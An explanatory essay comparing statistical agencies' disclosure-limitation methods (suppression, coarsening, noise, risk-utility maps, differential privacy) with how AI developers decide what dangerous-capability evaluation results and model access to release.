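# Releasing AI evaluation results and model access while limiting hazard: what statistical agencies' experience teaches

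## What statistical agencies and AI developers release, and what they withhold

AI developers test their most capable models to find out whether the models could help someone cause serious harm, for example by making a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. Governments, researchers and the public have good reasons to want the results, but some of the results, or close access to the model itself, could also help a person who intends the harm. Developers, and the outside bodies that test models for them (evaluators), therefore have to decide what to publish and how much access to give other people.

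Statistical agencies have worked on a similar problem for decades. They collect facts about people and firms in confidence, and their purpose is to publish figures computed from those facts. Their methods for publishing without exposing anyone are called disclosure limitation. It is less clear how useful these methods are to AI developers, whose secrets are of a different kind.

### The agency's double duty

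A statistical agency is a part of government that mainly gathers and analyses information to describe groups, for example how many people live in a county, what they earn and how they travel to work. The Office of Management and Budget, in *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024), recognises 16 in the US federal government, including the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The law gives them four responsibilities: to produce and release relevant and timely statistics, to be accurate, to be objective, and to protect the trust of the people who supplied the information by keeping their answers confidential and using them only for statistics.

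The Census Bureau has an older statute of its own, Title 13 of the US Code, which covers both releasing statistics and protecting the answers behind them. Section 8 allows the Secretary of Commerce to supply outsiders with tabulations and other statistical materials. The notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 13* explain that these must not disclose the information reported by any particular respondent (a person or firm that answered the agency's questions). Section 9 bars officials from using the answers for anything except statistics, publishing anything that would make a particular person's or establishment's answers identifiable, or letting anyone but sworn staff examine the individual returns. The Census Bureau's *Title 13* also gives the penalty in section 214, which is a fine of up to $5,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

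Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes (2001), in *Disclosure Risk vs. Data Utility*, point out that a statistical agency cannot protect people's answers by publishing nothing, because it has a mandate to disseminate data, and its users include firms, the media and interest groups as well as policymakers. They add that it must keep answers confidential both for ethical reasons and because its pledge of confidentiality affects how many people answer and how well.

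Some statisticians worry about a "data snooper", whom others call an intruder. This person has legitimate access to what the agency released and uses it for ends at odds with the agency's mission. Someone who breaks into the agency's computers poses a different problem, with different remedies. The definition applies fairly easily to AI. It covers a reader who takes a useful hint about weapons from a published safety report and an evaluator who uses permitted access for a harmful purpose, but not a thief who copies the model from the developer's servers.

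### Tabulations, microdata and research data centres

Agencies publish data in two main forms. Tabulations are counts or totals, and microdata are the records on individual people or firms from which the agency computes the tabulations. The Census Bureau's *Understanding and Using the American Community Survey Public Use Microdata Sample Files* (2021) gives an example of each from the same large household survey. The tabulation shows that 24,183 workers in Pittsburgh got to work by bus or trolley in 2012–2016. The microdata example is the record of a 22-year-old woman living in Pennsylvania who gets to work by bus or trolley. Two other records, for a 14-year-old boy and a 71-year-old woman, have the same household number as hers.

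That file contains no names, but the Bureau has reason to worry about it. The file has about 250 variables for each person and 200 for each housing unit, and a neighbour might need only a few of them to identify someone. Duncan and colleagues regard removing names as an obvious first step but usually an inadequate one, because an intruder can cheaply obtain voter lists or marketing databases that include names and match them against the nameless records.

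The Bureau withholds some detail in each form of release. Its tables cover areas as small as 600 to 3,000 residents, but only in categories the Bureau chose. Users can put their own questions to the public microdata, such as how many Gulf War veterans live in poverty, but only for much larger areas, and the file holds only about two-thirds of the survey's responses. The Bureau also cuts off extreme values, and at the time of the handbook it swapped a small number of records with similar ones from neighbouring areas. It is now phasing out swapping. After the dispute over the accuracy of the 2020 census, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) ruled out random changes to data in new publications, and the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) gives 2029 as the date by which this survey will have fully moved to the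 new policy.

For research that needs the full records, the Bureau runs 37 secure sites, described in the Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*. According to the Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data*, qualified researchers with approved projects may work there or, in some cases, through a secure remote connection. Although section 9 reserves individual returns for sworn staff, the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* explains that the Bureau may take on outsiders, including employees of private organisations, as temporary staff if they swear to observe section 9.

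### What an AI developer can release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or programming. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, so *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in any later training by the developer.

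A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether such a model can help cause serious harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the usual subjects as cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, along with manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy. The test may be a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule), red-teaming (in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour) or an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and without it, for instance with only an internet search. In all three, the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, so a low score may mean that the model is harmless or that the test was inadequate.

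AI developers usually publish evaluation results in a model report, also called a system card or model card, when they release the model. California now requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact material to the extent necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

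California's law resembles a statistical agency's double duty to publish information and protect what is confidential, but the duty to protect is much weaker. Title 13 makes disclosing confidential census data a crime punishable by prison, while the redaction clause in California's law only permits a developer to withhold information. The clause also lets developers withhold information for their own commercial benefit, a motive that a census office hardly has, so readers cannot easily tell whether a gap in a model report protects the public or the company.

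There are three things that a developer or evaluator can release: results, test materials and methods, and access to the model.

Results are the scores and the conclusions drawn from them. A result can be a single sentence. For example, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That finding is of great interest to governments, and it includes no instructions for making a weapon.

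Test materials and methods are the questions, the answer key, the scoring rules and the techniques testers used to draw out the model's best performance. Without them, a score can be nearly meaningless. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, describes how OpenAI changed a laboratory-protocol benchmark for its o3 model from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. This probably improved the test, but outsiders can interpret the new score only if the report documents the change. The paper also cites reports that give scores only for a model with its safeguards switched on, which can make the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. But a good question about weapons, together with its correct answer, may be too dangerous to publish.

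Access lets outsiders ask the model their own questions or look inside it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes levels of access, from seeing only the model's outputs to full use of its internals, including further training. More access makes tests better, but it also gives the evaluator more of the capability being tested. The paper gives the example of a malicious evaluator who gets help with a cyberattack from a version of the model that does not refuse such requests.

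### A model as something to copy or to lend

Access differs from the other two kinds of release because the developer need not give anything away permanently. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) builds a general approach on this point. Structured access is a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system, meant to prevent harmful use and to stop the user from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system.

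A developer can release a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, or keep the weights and let people use the model. Anyone who has the weights can inspect, copy and share them, and can run the model on a suitable computer. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example of the second approach. Approved users sent text to the model over the internet and got text back, while the weights stayed with the company. Shevlane notes that OpenAI did this partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared mass-produced disinformation.

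It is hard to publish a model and withhold only the dangerous part. Microsoft researchers built a chatbot called DialoGPT whose replies were often offensive, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found substitute code online and had a working chatbot, offensive replies included. Shevlane thinks this is typical of practical know-how, which has "no sweet spot" because people know either too little to use it or enough to use it for anything. A developer also cannot recall published information after learning that it is dangerous, or stop the first recipients from passing it on. A developer who lends a tool instead can watch how people use it, bar those who break the rules, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful.

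These advantages depend on the developer keeping the weights. They vanish for open-weight models, whose developers publish the file for anyone to download.

### The two fields side by side

| Statistical agency | AI developer or evaluator | What the pair has in common |
|---|---|---|
| Public-use file | Public report | Anyone can read it, including an intruder, and the publisher cannot take it back |
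| Research data centre | Controlled evaluator access | A few approved outsiders see more, under supervision |
| A respondent's record | A hazardous detail, such as the correct answer to a question about weapons | Useful results depend on it, but it must not get out |

This comparison is a way of reasoning about the two problems and does not show that they are the same. Applying each statistical method in turn to an AI case reveals the comparison's limits.

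AI evaluation results closely resemble statistical agencies' data in some respects. A benchmark score is a tabulation computed from many individual questions and answers, which are its microdata. The hazard is probably mostly in these individual items, just as a survey's confidential facts are mostly in its individual records.

One large difference is that statistical agencies developed their methods for facts, while much of what an AI developer wants to withhold is know-how. Shevlane argues that selective disclosure works well for factual information such as personal medical data, where the holder can share some facts and keep others private, but works badly for "how to" information. Rounding a person's income to the nearest $5,000, for example, has no obvious counterpart for a laboratory technique. The people who could be harmed also differ. Census respondents gave the agency their information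 in return for a promise of confidentiality, but the victims of an AI-assisted attack would mostly be people who had no dealings with the developer.

### Who needs the information, and for what

Governments have to decide whether to act on a risk before the evidence is complete. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting can leave society exposed. Test results help with that decision and give officials time to prepare defences before a capability spreads. A government can also receive more information than the public does. Large developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, and the law exempts those summaries from public-records requests.

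Other developers want methods more than scores. A company that learns how a competitor drew out a dangerous capability can run the same test on its own model and strengthen its safeguards. But the competitor may prefer to withhold the most useful details for commercial reasons unrelated to safety.

Independent evaluators need all three kinds of release because their job is to check the developer's claims. They can use the developer's internal results and safeguard details to look for what its staff missed. Lasting access to one fixed version of the model lets them repeat a test and see whether they get the same result. Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators often get much less access and information than this, and have days rather than weeks to do the work.

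Academics would use published methods to criticise the tests and build better ones. McCaslin and colleagues hope for the kind of cumulative progress that reporting standards brought to clinical trials. Some of this work also requires access to the model. Shevlane suggests that developers give academic researchers controlled access to a private model's internal workings, so that they can learn how it functions without being able to rebuild it.

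The public mostly wants to know whether to believe a company that says its product is safe. McCaslin and colleagues give reasons not to take such claims on trust, including Volkswagen's manipulation of its diesel emissions tests and Merck's concealment of worrying data about the painkiller Vioxx. But intruders can also read whatever a developer publishes for the public. When a detail is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show it to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the model report.

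## Defining the hazard and weighing it against usefulness

Judging how dangerous a published detail is requires some idea of who might misuse it. Duncan and colleagues treat the intruder as someone who looks at a release and decides whether to try to identify anyone in it. The agency picks a protection method that it hopes will deter the intruder. But it has to guess what the intruder knows and wants, and there may be several intruders who differ in both. They advise agencies to look at the release from the intruder's point of view and to protect against the worst intruder.

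### What the intruder wants and already knows

Disclosure risk then has three components: how easily the intruder can infer a target value, such as a particular teacher's income; what the intruder would gain or lose by inferring correctly, inferring wrongly or making no inference; and how much the intruder's inferences would harm the agency.

Wrong inferences count as part of the hazard because they can also do harm. A lender who matches someone to the wrong record may refuse that person a loan, and the statistical agency may lose the public's trust whether or not the match was right. With AI misuse, a mistake mostly hurts the intruder, who wastes time and money on a method that doesn't work and may get caught.

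The difficulty of the inference depends on what the intruder knows at the start, and Duncan and colleagues distinguish three states of knowledge. With population knowledge, the intruder knows only that the target belongs to the population the agency sampled. With sample knowledge, the intruder knows that the target is somewhere in the data, as almost everyone is in a census. With record knowledge, the intruder can pick out the target's own record, usually by matching it against an outside list that includes names. *Database Security and Confidentiality* (Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes, 2004) mentions the voter files of the two main US political parties, which held names, addresses, ages, income ranges and marital statuses for some 168 million people.

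An AI developer can similarly ask whether an intruder among its readers knows some biology, knows which model has a weakness, or already has the prompt that exploits it. The intruder to worry about may not be the most knowledgeable one. A hint about a laboratory step probably helps someone between novice and expert the most, because a novice may be unable to use it and an expert may not need it.

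### The risk-utility map

A risk-utility map plots each possible release as a point, with data utility on one axis and disclosure risk on the other. If the agency can adjust a setting, such as the amount of random noise it adds, changing that setting traces out a curve.

In the simplest case, an agency holds the incomes of n people, sampled from a population in which incomes have variance σ² (a measure of spread, whose square root σ is the standard deviation). Instead of each income x, the agency publishes x + e, where e is a random error with an average of zero and a variance of λ².

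A legitimate user wants to estimate the population's average income and takes the average of the published values. Each published value has variance σ² + λ², since the noise is independent of the incomes, and averaging n values divides the variance by n. The user's expected squared error is therefore (σ² + λ²)/n. Duncan and colleagues define utility as the reciprocal of this error:

U = n/(σ² + λ²)

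An intruder with record knowledge wants one person's income and simply reads the published value. The intruder's error is e, and its expected square is λ². Risk is again the reciprocal:

R = 1/λ²

Without noise, the risk is infinite because the intruder reads the exact income. More noise lowers both R and U, but at different rates, because the user averages the noise over n people while the intruder faces the full noise on a single record.

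In the worked example, n is 200, σ² is 1, and the agency will tolerate a risk of at most 5. Solving 1/λ² = 5 gives a noise variance of exactly 0.20 and a utility of 200/1.20, or about 167. The published answer is a variance of 0.21 and a utility of 165, which corresponds to a risk of about 4.8, so it seems to have been chosen just inside the limit. Without noise the utility would be 200, so the protection reduces it by about a sixth. In return, the intruder's typical error is at least 0.45 standard deviations.

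An intruder who cannot find the target's record does much worse. Their best guess is the average, and for a target at a typical distance from the average the risk is n/((n + 1)σ² + λ²). Without noise, this risk is 200/201, far below the limit of 5, so the agency does not need to add any. Measures that stop the intruder from finding the record, such as publishing only a sample, can therefore replace a lot of noise.

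The limit of 5 is arbitrary, but an agency can derive a limit from something people understand. In the 2004 paper, a manager who is about to release teachers' salaries decides that an intruder's estimate of a salary should be off by at least $5,000. The salaries have a standard deviation of $13,300, so the variance of the noise must be about 14% of the variance of the salaries. The manager chooses about 15%. By the formula, users then lose about 13% of the data's utility for estimating the average salary.

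Both papers stress that an agency should fit its definitions of R and U to the case, and their examples show how much this matters. Suppose a user wants to know how strongly one variable depends on another, and the agency has added noise only to the explanatory variable. The estimate will be too close to zero. A user who knows the amount of noise can correct for this, and in one example publishing that number roughly doubles the utility. But an intruder can sometimes use the same number to make a similar correction.

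The method can also fail completely, depending on what the intruder knows. Duncan and colleagues tried adding noise to the household incomes of part-time private school teachers, which ran from $2,000 to $95,200. If the intruder knows that the target has the highest income, noise with 12% of the original variance keeps the intruder's typical error above $5,000, and users retain 89% of the utility. If the intruder knows that the target has the lowest income, no amount of noise is enough, because published incomes cannot fall below zero and a guess that is too low can miss by at most $2,000.

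A map can also show that extra protection is hardly worth having. Two statisticians, Kim and Winkler, added noise to 64,998 records from a 1993 housing survey and then tried to reidentify 771 of them, chosen for their unusual combinations of characteristics. They used the original file as the intruder's outside information, which is close to the worst case. Duncan and colleagues plotted the results. As the noise variance rose from 0.5% to 23% of the data's own variance, utility fell from nearly 100% to 81% of its original level. A noise variance nine times that of the data cut utility to 10%. Yet the share of targets correctly reidentified fell only slightly, staying between 10% and 17% throughout. Duncan and colleagues conclude that there is little value in going beyond a noise variance of about 20%. Perhaps the targets' unusual categories made them identifiable however much noise was added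 to the numbers.

### Measuring risk against a baseline

The R in these formulas is an absolute measure of how close the intruder gets to the truth, including whatever the intruder knew before the release. This can give absurd results. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neighbour who is already almost certain of someone's race and marital status. If the agency publishes only a very noisy count of the national population, the neighbour learns nothing about that person, but an absolute measure still assigns the release a high risk.

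They consider two baselines that avoid this: what the intruder believed before the release, and what the intruder would have learned from the same release if the target's record had not been in the data. In their medical analogy, absolute risk is like a patient's chance of dying within some number of months. The before-and-after comparison is like the change in that chance after a treatment. The leave-one-out comparison is like a clinical trial, in which doctors compare treated patients with similar patients who took a placebo.

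The two baselines give different answers when a release contains general knowledge. A large American study begun in the 1950s established that smoking causes cancer, and insurers may have raised smokers' premiums as a result. A before-and-after comparison counts this as a loss of privacy for every smoker, including those who took no part, but a leave-one-out comparison doesn't, because insurers would have learned the same thing without any particular participant. In 2010, 89% of Montana's population was white and of no other race, so anyone can guess a Montanan's race with 89% accuracy. An agency that used an absolute measure might have to hide that figure, whereas the leave-one-out baseline allows the agency to publish it and protects only information about how a person differs from it.

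The leave-one-out idea underlies differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change the probability of any published result. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the limit. With an ε of 0.1, including someone's record can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely. With an ε of 2.5, it can make a result at most about 12 times as likely.

Jarmin and colleagues score the approaches on 13 desirable properties, one of which no method can have. The leave-one-out baseline has nine, the before-and-after baseline eight, and absolute risk three at most. The scores deserve some suspicion because Jarmin and colleagues drew up the list themselves, and most of them worked at the Census Bureau, which had just used differential privacy in the 2020 census. (Their critics had also been disputing baselines, in an argument over how well guessing would have done against the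 2010 census.) The example of the neighbour is convincing without the scores. But Jarmin and colleagues concede that the starting level also matters, because a tenfold rise in an intruder's confidence may be acceptable if that confidence starts at 0.0001, and less so if it starts much higher.

The before-and-after baseline is the natural one for AI, and uplift studies already use something close to it. The baseline has to reflect what a particular intruder could find. Jarmin and colleagues warn against treating facts as harmless because they are "already out there", since a company like Amazon may hold facts that a nosy neighbour does not. A developer who argues that a weapons-related detail is in the scientific literature should likewise ask who could find it there and recognise its importance.

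The leave-one-out baseline transfers badly to AI because it treats general knowledge as harmless, and a method for making a pathogen is general knowledge. Jarmin and colleagues mention one case that resembles the AI problem. If the Census Bureau found that the main users of a data product were foreign intelligence agencies trying to manipulate US elections, it would probably stop publishing it, even if nobody's confidential answers were at risk. They regard this as a policy decision separate from disclosure limitation, but such decisions make up most of the problem for an AI developer.

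A developer could still adapt the test by leaving out an item from the report instead of a person. The developer would compare what an intruder could do with the whole report and with the report minus one table or example, then judge whether the item's value to readers justifies the difference.

### Who chooses the point on the curve

A risk-utility curve shows which combinations of risk and utility are available, but someone still has to choose one. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (Abowd and Schmutte, 2018) argues that this is a choice for society and not a technical matter. Accuracy and privacy protection are both public goods in this setting. Everyone can use the same statistics, and everyone in the data gets the same privacy guarantee, so individuals cannot choose their own level of either.

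Their model combines a production frontier, which gives the most accurate statistics available at each level of ε, with a social welfare function, which adds up how much people dislike losing privacy and how much they value accuracy. The best point is where the extra accuracy from a slightly larger ε equals the extra accuracy people would demand as compensation for the lost privacy.

They illustrate this with federal money for disadvantaged pupils, which the government divides among about 13,000 school districts according to published counts of eligible children. Suppose the Census Bureau protects each count with random noise of variance 2/ε². The total expected squared error is then 2 × 13,000/ε², which falls at a rate of 4 × 13,000/ε³ as ε rises.

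The privacy loss falls on 46 million children. Abowd and Schmutte value a unit of it at $1,400 per child, roughly what identity theft costs a victim. Dividing the total for all the children by 20 million, the average squared spending per pupil, gives about 3,220 in the same units as the error in the counts. If privacy and accuracy have equal weight, then 52,000/ε³ = 3,220, and ε is about 2.52.

| Basis for the choice | ε | Typical funding error per district | Error per pupil |
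|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on privacy and accuracy | 2.52 | $2,509 | $0.70 |
| More weight on accuracy, because misallocated money affects everyone | 4.74 | $1,334 | $0.38 |
| A value of the kind privacy advocates recommend | 0.1 | about $63,000 | about $18 |

The arithmetic is sound, but I would not trust the 2.52 because the inputs are weak. The cost of identity theft is a stand-in for a preference that nobody has measured well, and Abowd and Schmutte admit that there is "virtually no evidence" on the social value of public statistics. The model is more useful for separating the frontier, which engineers can work out, from the weight on privacy, which is a political judgement. Changing that weight changes the answer a lot.

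### An ordinal map for an AI evaluation

AI evaluators have even less to put into such a model. They can often say that one release is more hazardous than another, but seldom by how much, so the most they can justify is an ordinal map, which only ranks the options. Some statisticians doubt that even their own field should rely on more than that. In *Risk-Utility Paradigms for Statistical Disclosure Limitation*, Cox, Karr and Kinney (2011) argue that weighing risk against utility is a powerful way to think about a release but an inadequate basis for acting.

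A hypothetical developer has used a private set of questions to test whether its model can help people fix failed virology experiments. The model scored higher than trained biologists. The developer has four options, which draw on the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, an industry body's proposal for which details to publish, which to share with trusted experts and which to keep private.

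| Option | What the developer releases | Usefulness (1 = least) | Hazard (1 = least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The overall risk level, in one sentence | 1 | 1 |
| B | A public report with the type of test, the scores of the model and the biologists, the test's limitations, and one question with the virus's name removed | 2 | 2 |
| C | The same public report, plus detailed methods and threat scenarios for a small trusted group | 3 | 3 |
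| D | All questions, answers and methods, for anyone | 4 | 4 |

Even option A carries some hazard. The Forum distinguishes information hazards, in which true information helps someone do harm, from attention hazards, in which publicity draws attention to a harmful idea. An intruder can learn which model to try from a one-sentence verdict, even if it contains no instructions.

The developer cannot choose among these four options by rank alone, because each more useful option is also more hazardous. But the ranks are enough to rule out some bad variants. For example, if the developer left the virus's name in option B, readers would understand the test hardly any better, and an intruder would learn which virus to look into. The developer can reject this variant without estimating usefulness or hazard numerically.

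Usefulness also depends on the reader. The public sees the same report under C as under B, so C is more useful only to governments and other developers. Its extra hazard depends on whether this trusted group keeps the details to itself.

The ranking can also change with the result. If the model had failed the test, the methods would reveal less about how to misuse it. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall risk level. But if a developer follows this rule consistently, readers can infer from an unusually thin report that the result was bad.

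Under the Forum's deliberately cautious tiers, information should be shared more widely only when there is high confidence that it will not create a hazard. The companies being tested chose this point on the curve, and requiring them to explain their choice would partly remedy that. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, asks evaluators how they balance transparency against misuse when deciding what to disclose. A ranking like the one above, with a reason for each position, would be a reasonable answer.

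### How misuse differs from a loss of privacy

In the statistical models, the people at risk are the people in the data. In Abowd and Schmutte's model, each person weighs a loss of privacy against the benefit of better statistics, and the planner adds up the results. Most victims of an AI-assisted attack would not be counted in that sum, and many may live in countries whose governments have no say over the developer. The leave-one-out baseline also loses its moral appeal, because part of its justification is that people can protect themselves by declining to answer a survey, and potential victims of a pandemic have no such option.

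The size of the harm is a harder problem, because the formula R = 1/λ² describes an average error. An average makes sense when an agency has many records and a disclosure does limited damage, but misuse may be very rare and enormously destructive. Suppose a release adds a one-in-a-million chance per year of an attack that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is one a year. If the added chance is really one in ten thousand, the expected number is a hundred a year, and no developer has the evidence to tell these two cases apart. Kim and Winkler could count how many of their 771 targets they reidentified, but a developer can't count attacks that haven't happened and has to rely on indirect measures, such as how well novices do on laboratory tasks.

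Misuse also has no agreed unit. An error in a salary estimate is measured in dollars, so halving it has a clear meaning. Building a weapon takes a series of steps, and someone who knows nine of ten may still be unable to do anything or may need only one search to find the last. A test score doesn't show which is true. Statistical agencies have a milder version of this problem, as the $1,400 stand-in shows, but they can at least say what they are approximating.

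Finally, the publisher's interests differ from the public's. Abowd, Schmutte and colleagues (2019), in *Suboptimal Provision of Privacy and Statistical Accuracy When They are Public Goods*, model a private firm that takes over a statistical agency's work. The firm has to pay people for the use of their data, and anyone can use the statistics once they are published. Only the customer who values accuracy most is willing to pay, so the firm ignores the benefit to everyone else. Abowd and colleagues prove that it therefore supplies too little accuracy and too much privacy. They add that the conclusion would probably reverse if the firm could use its customers' data without paying.

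An AI developer has reasons both to publish too little about dangers and to be careless about what it does publish. It gains little when a frank report helps outsiders, and it doesn't bear the full harm that a publication does to strangers. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on whether a result flatters the product. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades AI companies on their openness, companies have an incentive to publish evaluation results that make their products look more capable than their competitors'. They share less about risks, where they scored only 32%.

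Voluntary commitments leave plenty of room for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise that it will "aim to share relevant information" with governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. The review notes that the developer decides what that information includes, and that the framework contains no commitment to publish evaluation reports on models in use.

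Commercial and public risks are easy to confuse because the same disclosure often involves both. Charnock and colleagues note that showing evaluators a model's training data helps them work out which dangerous capabilities it may have learned, but increases both intellectual property and security risks. Only the security risk belongs on the hazard axis of a risk-utility map. A developer that wants to withhold something to protect its business can say so separately, and readers can judge that reason.

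## Choosing between withholding, coarsening and adding noise

Once an agency has decided how much risk to accept, it has to choose whether to leave values out, publish them in less detail or change them at random. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005) covers more than a dozen variants of these methods. Most have some counterpart in reporting on an AI model. The exception is random changes, which work well for statistics about large numbers of people but badly for a finding about what one model can do.

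### Suppression

Suppression protects a value by leaving it out. For a table, the agency first needs a rule for which cells are unsafe to publish, and the simplest is a minimum count. If a cell covers one brewery, the published total is that brewery's revenue. If it covers two, each can subtract its own revenue to find the other's. Three is therefore the lowest workable minimum, and many agencies set it higher. Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, finds no clear best value. A higher minimum makes the figures less useful and may mask new risks.

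A minimum count doesn't rule out a cell that one firm dominates. Suppose six breweries earn a total of $100 million, with the largest earning $80 million and the second largest $15 million. Under a dominance rule, the cell is unsafe if the largest firm's share exceeds some limit, such as 60%. Under the p-percent rule, it is unsafe if one firm could estimate another's revenue too closely. Here the second brewery can subtract its own $15 million from the total and conclude that the largest earns at most $85 million, which is within about 6% of the truth. If the agency wants a margin of at least 10%, it has to suppress the cell. US guidance has favoured the p-percent rule and advised agencies to keep the percentage secret.

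Tables usually include row and column totals, which can reveal a suppressed value. In this made-up table, only one firm brews beer in the South, so its figure of 15 is unsafe to publish.

| Revenue, $ million | Bakeries | Breweries | Dairies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 | 50 | 10 | 80 |
| South | 30 | 15 | 25 | 70 |
| East | 40 | 35 | 45 | 120 |
| Total | 90 | 100 | 80 | 270 |

If the agency blanks only the figure for breweries in the South, anyone can work it out from the South's row, since 70 − 30 − 25 = 15. Blanking the South's dairies as well prevents that, but anyone can still work it out from the brewery column, since 100 − 50 − 35 = 15. The agency therefore has to blank a rectangle of cells, for example the breweries and dairies in both the South and the East. Statisticians call the extra blanks complementary suppressions.

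To protect the revenue of the South's brewery, the agency has also withheld three figures that were safe to publish. If the brewery earns x, the remaining figures imply that the South's dairies earn 40 − x, the East's breweries 50 − x and the East's dairies 30 + x. None of the four revenues can be negative, so x lies between 0 and 40, and the table does not narrow the range further.

Blanking cells in the North rather than the East would have hidden $100 million of revenue instead of $120 million. But the North's dairies would then earn x − 5, so readers could work out that x is at least 5, which would make the protection slightly weaker. Either pattern fails if the South has only one dairy firm, because that firm can subtract its own revenue of 25 from 40.

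In microdata, agencies suppress individual answers, and the losses can be uneven. *Measuring Utility and Information Loss*, a guide for people who anonymise survey files, gives an example in which software blanked the region in 81 of 2,000 records, or about 4%. The before-and-after counts show that all 81 came from two of the six regions, and that one of those regions had 56 of its 336 records blanked this way, or one in six.

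### Coarsening, top-coding and samples

Coarsening means publishing values in less detail, for example by rounding incomes, grouping ages into ranges or merging counties into states. According to the Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance*, its main attraction is that a coarsened figure is still true. How much usefulness the data loses depends on the variable and the user. Duncan and colleagues point out that coarsening gender would destroy the variable, and that the researchers who could contribute the most usually need finer data.

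The US Bureau of Economic Analysis was ready to start adding noise to its figures when the Commerce Department banned the method in 2026. The bureau turned to coarsening instead, merging and rounding figures, which it says lets it publish more data. PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer* notes that agencies have generally combined coarsening with other methods and not relied on it as the main defence. One weakness is that readers can compare overlapping ranges, for example by subtracting the count for ages 18–24 from the count for ages 18–25 to get the number of 25-year-olds.

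Top-coding is coarsening at the top of a scale. An agency might replace every income above $200,000 with "$200,000 or more", because very high incomes are easy to recognise. If nine people earn $50,000 and one earns $1 million, their average income is $145,000, but a user who treats the top-coded income as $200,000 would calculate an average of $65,000.

An agency can also publish a random sample of its records. An intruder who finds a record that matches a neighbour then can't be sure it is the neighbour's, because someone outside the sample might match equally well. Sampling makes estimates less precise. If the agency publishes one record in ten, the standard error of an average is about three times as large. Sampling also does little to protect unusual people. If a county has only one 34-year-old widowed dentist with six children, and she is in the sample, an intruder who knows those facts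 can be certain of the match.

### Swapping, noise and synthetic data

Swapping exchanges details between similar records, for example by moving two households of the same size into each other's neighbourhoods. Each neighbourhood keeps its true population, but its figures on age or race become less reliable. The privacy researcher Desfontaines writes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Census Bureau relied mainly on swapping for its censuses from 1990 to 2010. Agencies usually keep the details of the swapping secret, so users can't allow for the errors.

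When an agency adds noise to its results, it can publish how much it added. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 barely affects a count of 10,000 but makes a count of 12 nearly useless. Adding noise can still be the only way to publish detailed tables. EIG's *A new threat to economic data* gives the example of the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which break down US hiring and earnings by industry, place and the workers' age, sex, race and education.

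Changing individual values can leave one statistic almost intact and badly distort another. In a second example from the guide to anonymised survey files, the changes raised the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, from 34 to 67. Someone who checked only average income would have missed this, because the average rose by only 2%.

To make synthetic data, an agency fits a statistical model to the confidential records and publishes artificial records drawn from the model. These preserve the relationships that the model includes, but a researcher who looks for a different relationship may find nothing, or something false. A model that fits the confidential records too closely can also reproduce real people's records.

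Under the 2026 ban, swapping and synthetic data count as noise. Brookings' *What's the noise* reports that many experts believe agencies will have to suppress and merge more data as a result.

### The same methods in a model report

A developer that suppresses a finding by leaving it out of the model report faces the same subtraction problem. Suppose a benchmark has 40 questions on biology, 40 on chemistry and 20 on radiological weapons, and the developer withholds the radiological score because it is alarming. The report gives scores of 62% overall and 55% each for biology and chemistry. Readers can work out that the model got 62 questions right, 44 of them in biology and chemistry, so it answered 18 of the 20 radiological questions correctly, or 90%. To prevent this, the developer has to withhold a second subject's score or the overall score.

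Readers can also infer withheld results from clues that are not numerical. If a company releases a model with new safeguards against biological misuse, readers can guess roughly what its tests found, even if the report omits the results. A statistical agency can use software to check a table for values that a reader could recover, but a developer has to use judgement to check its prose.

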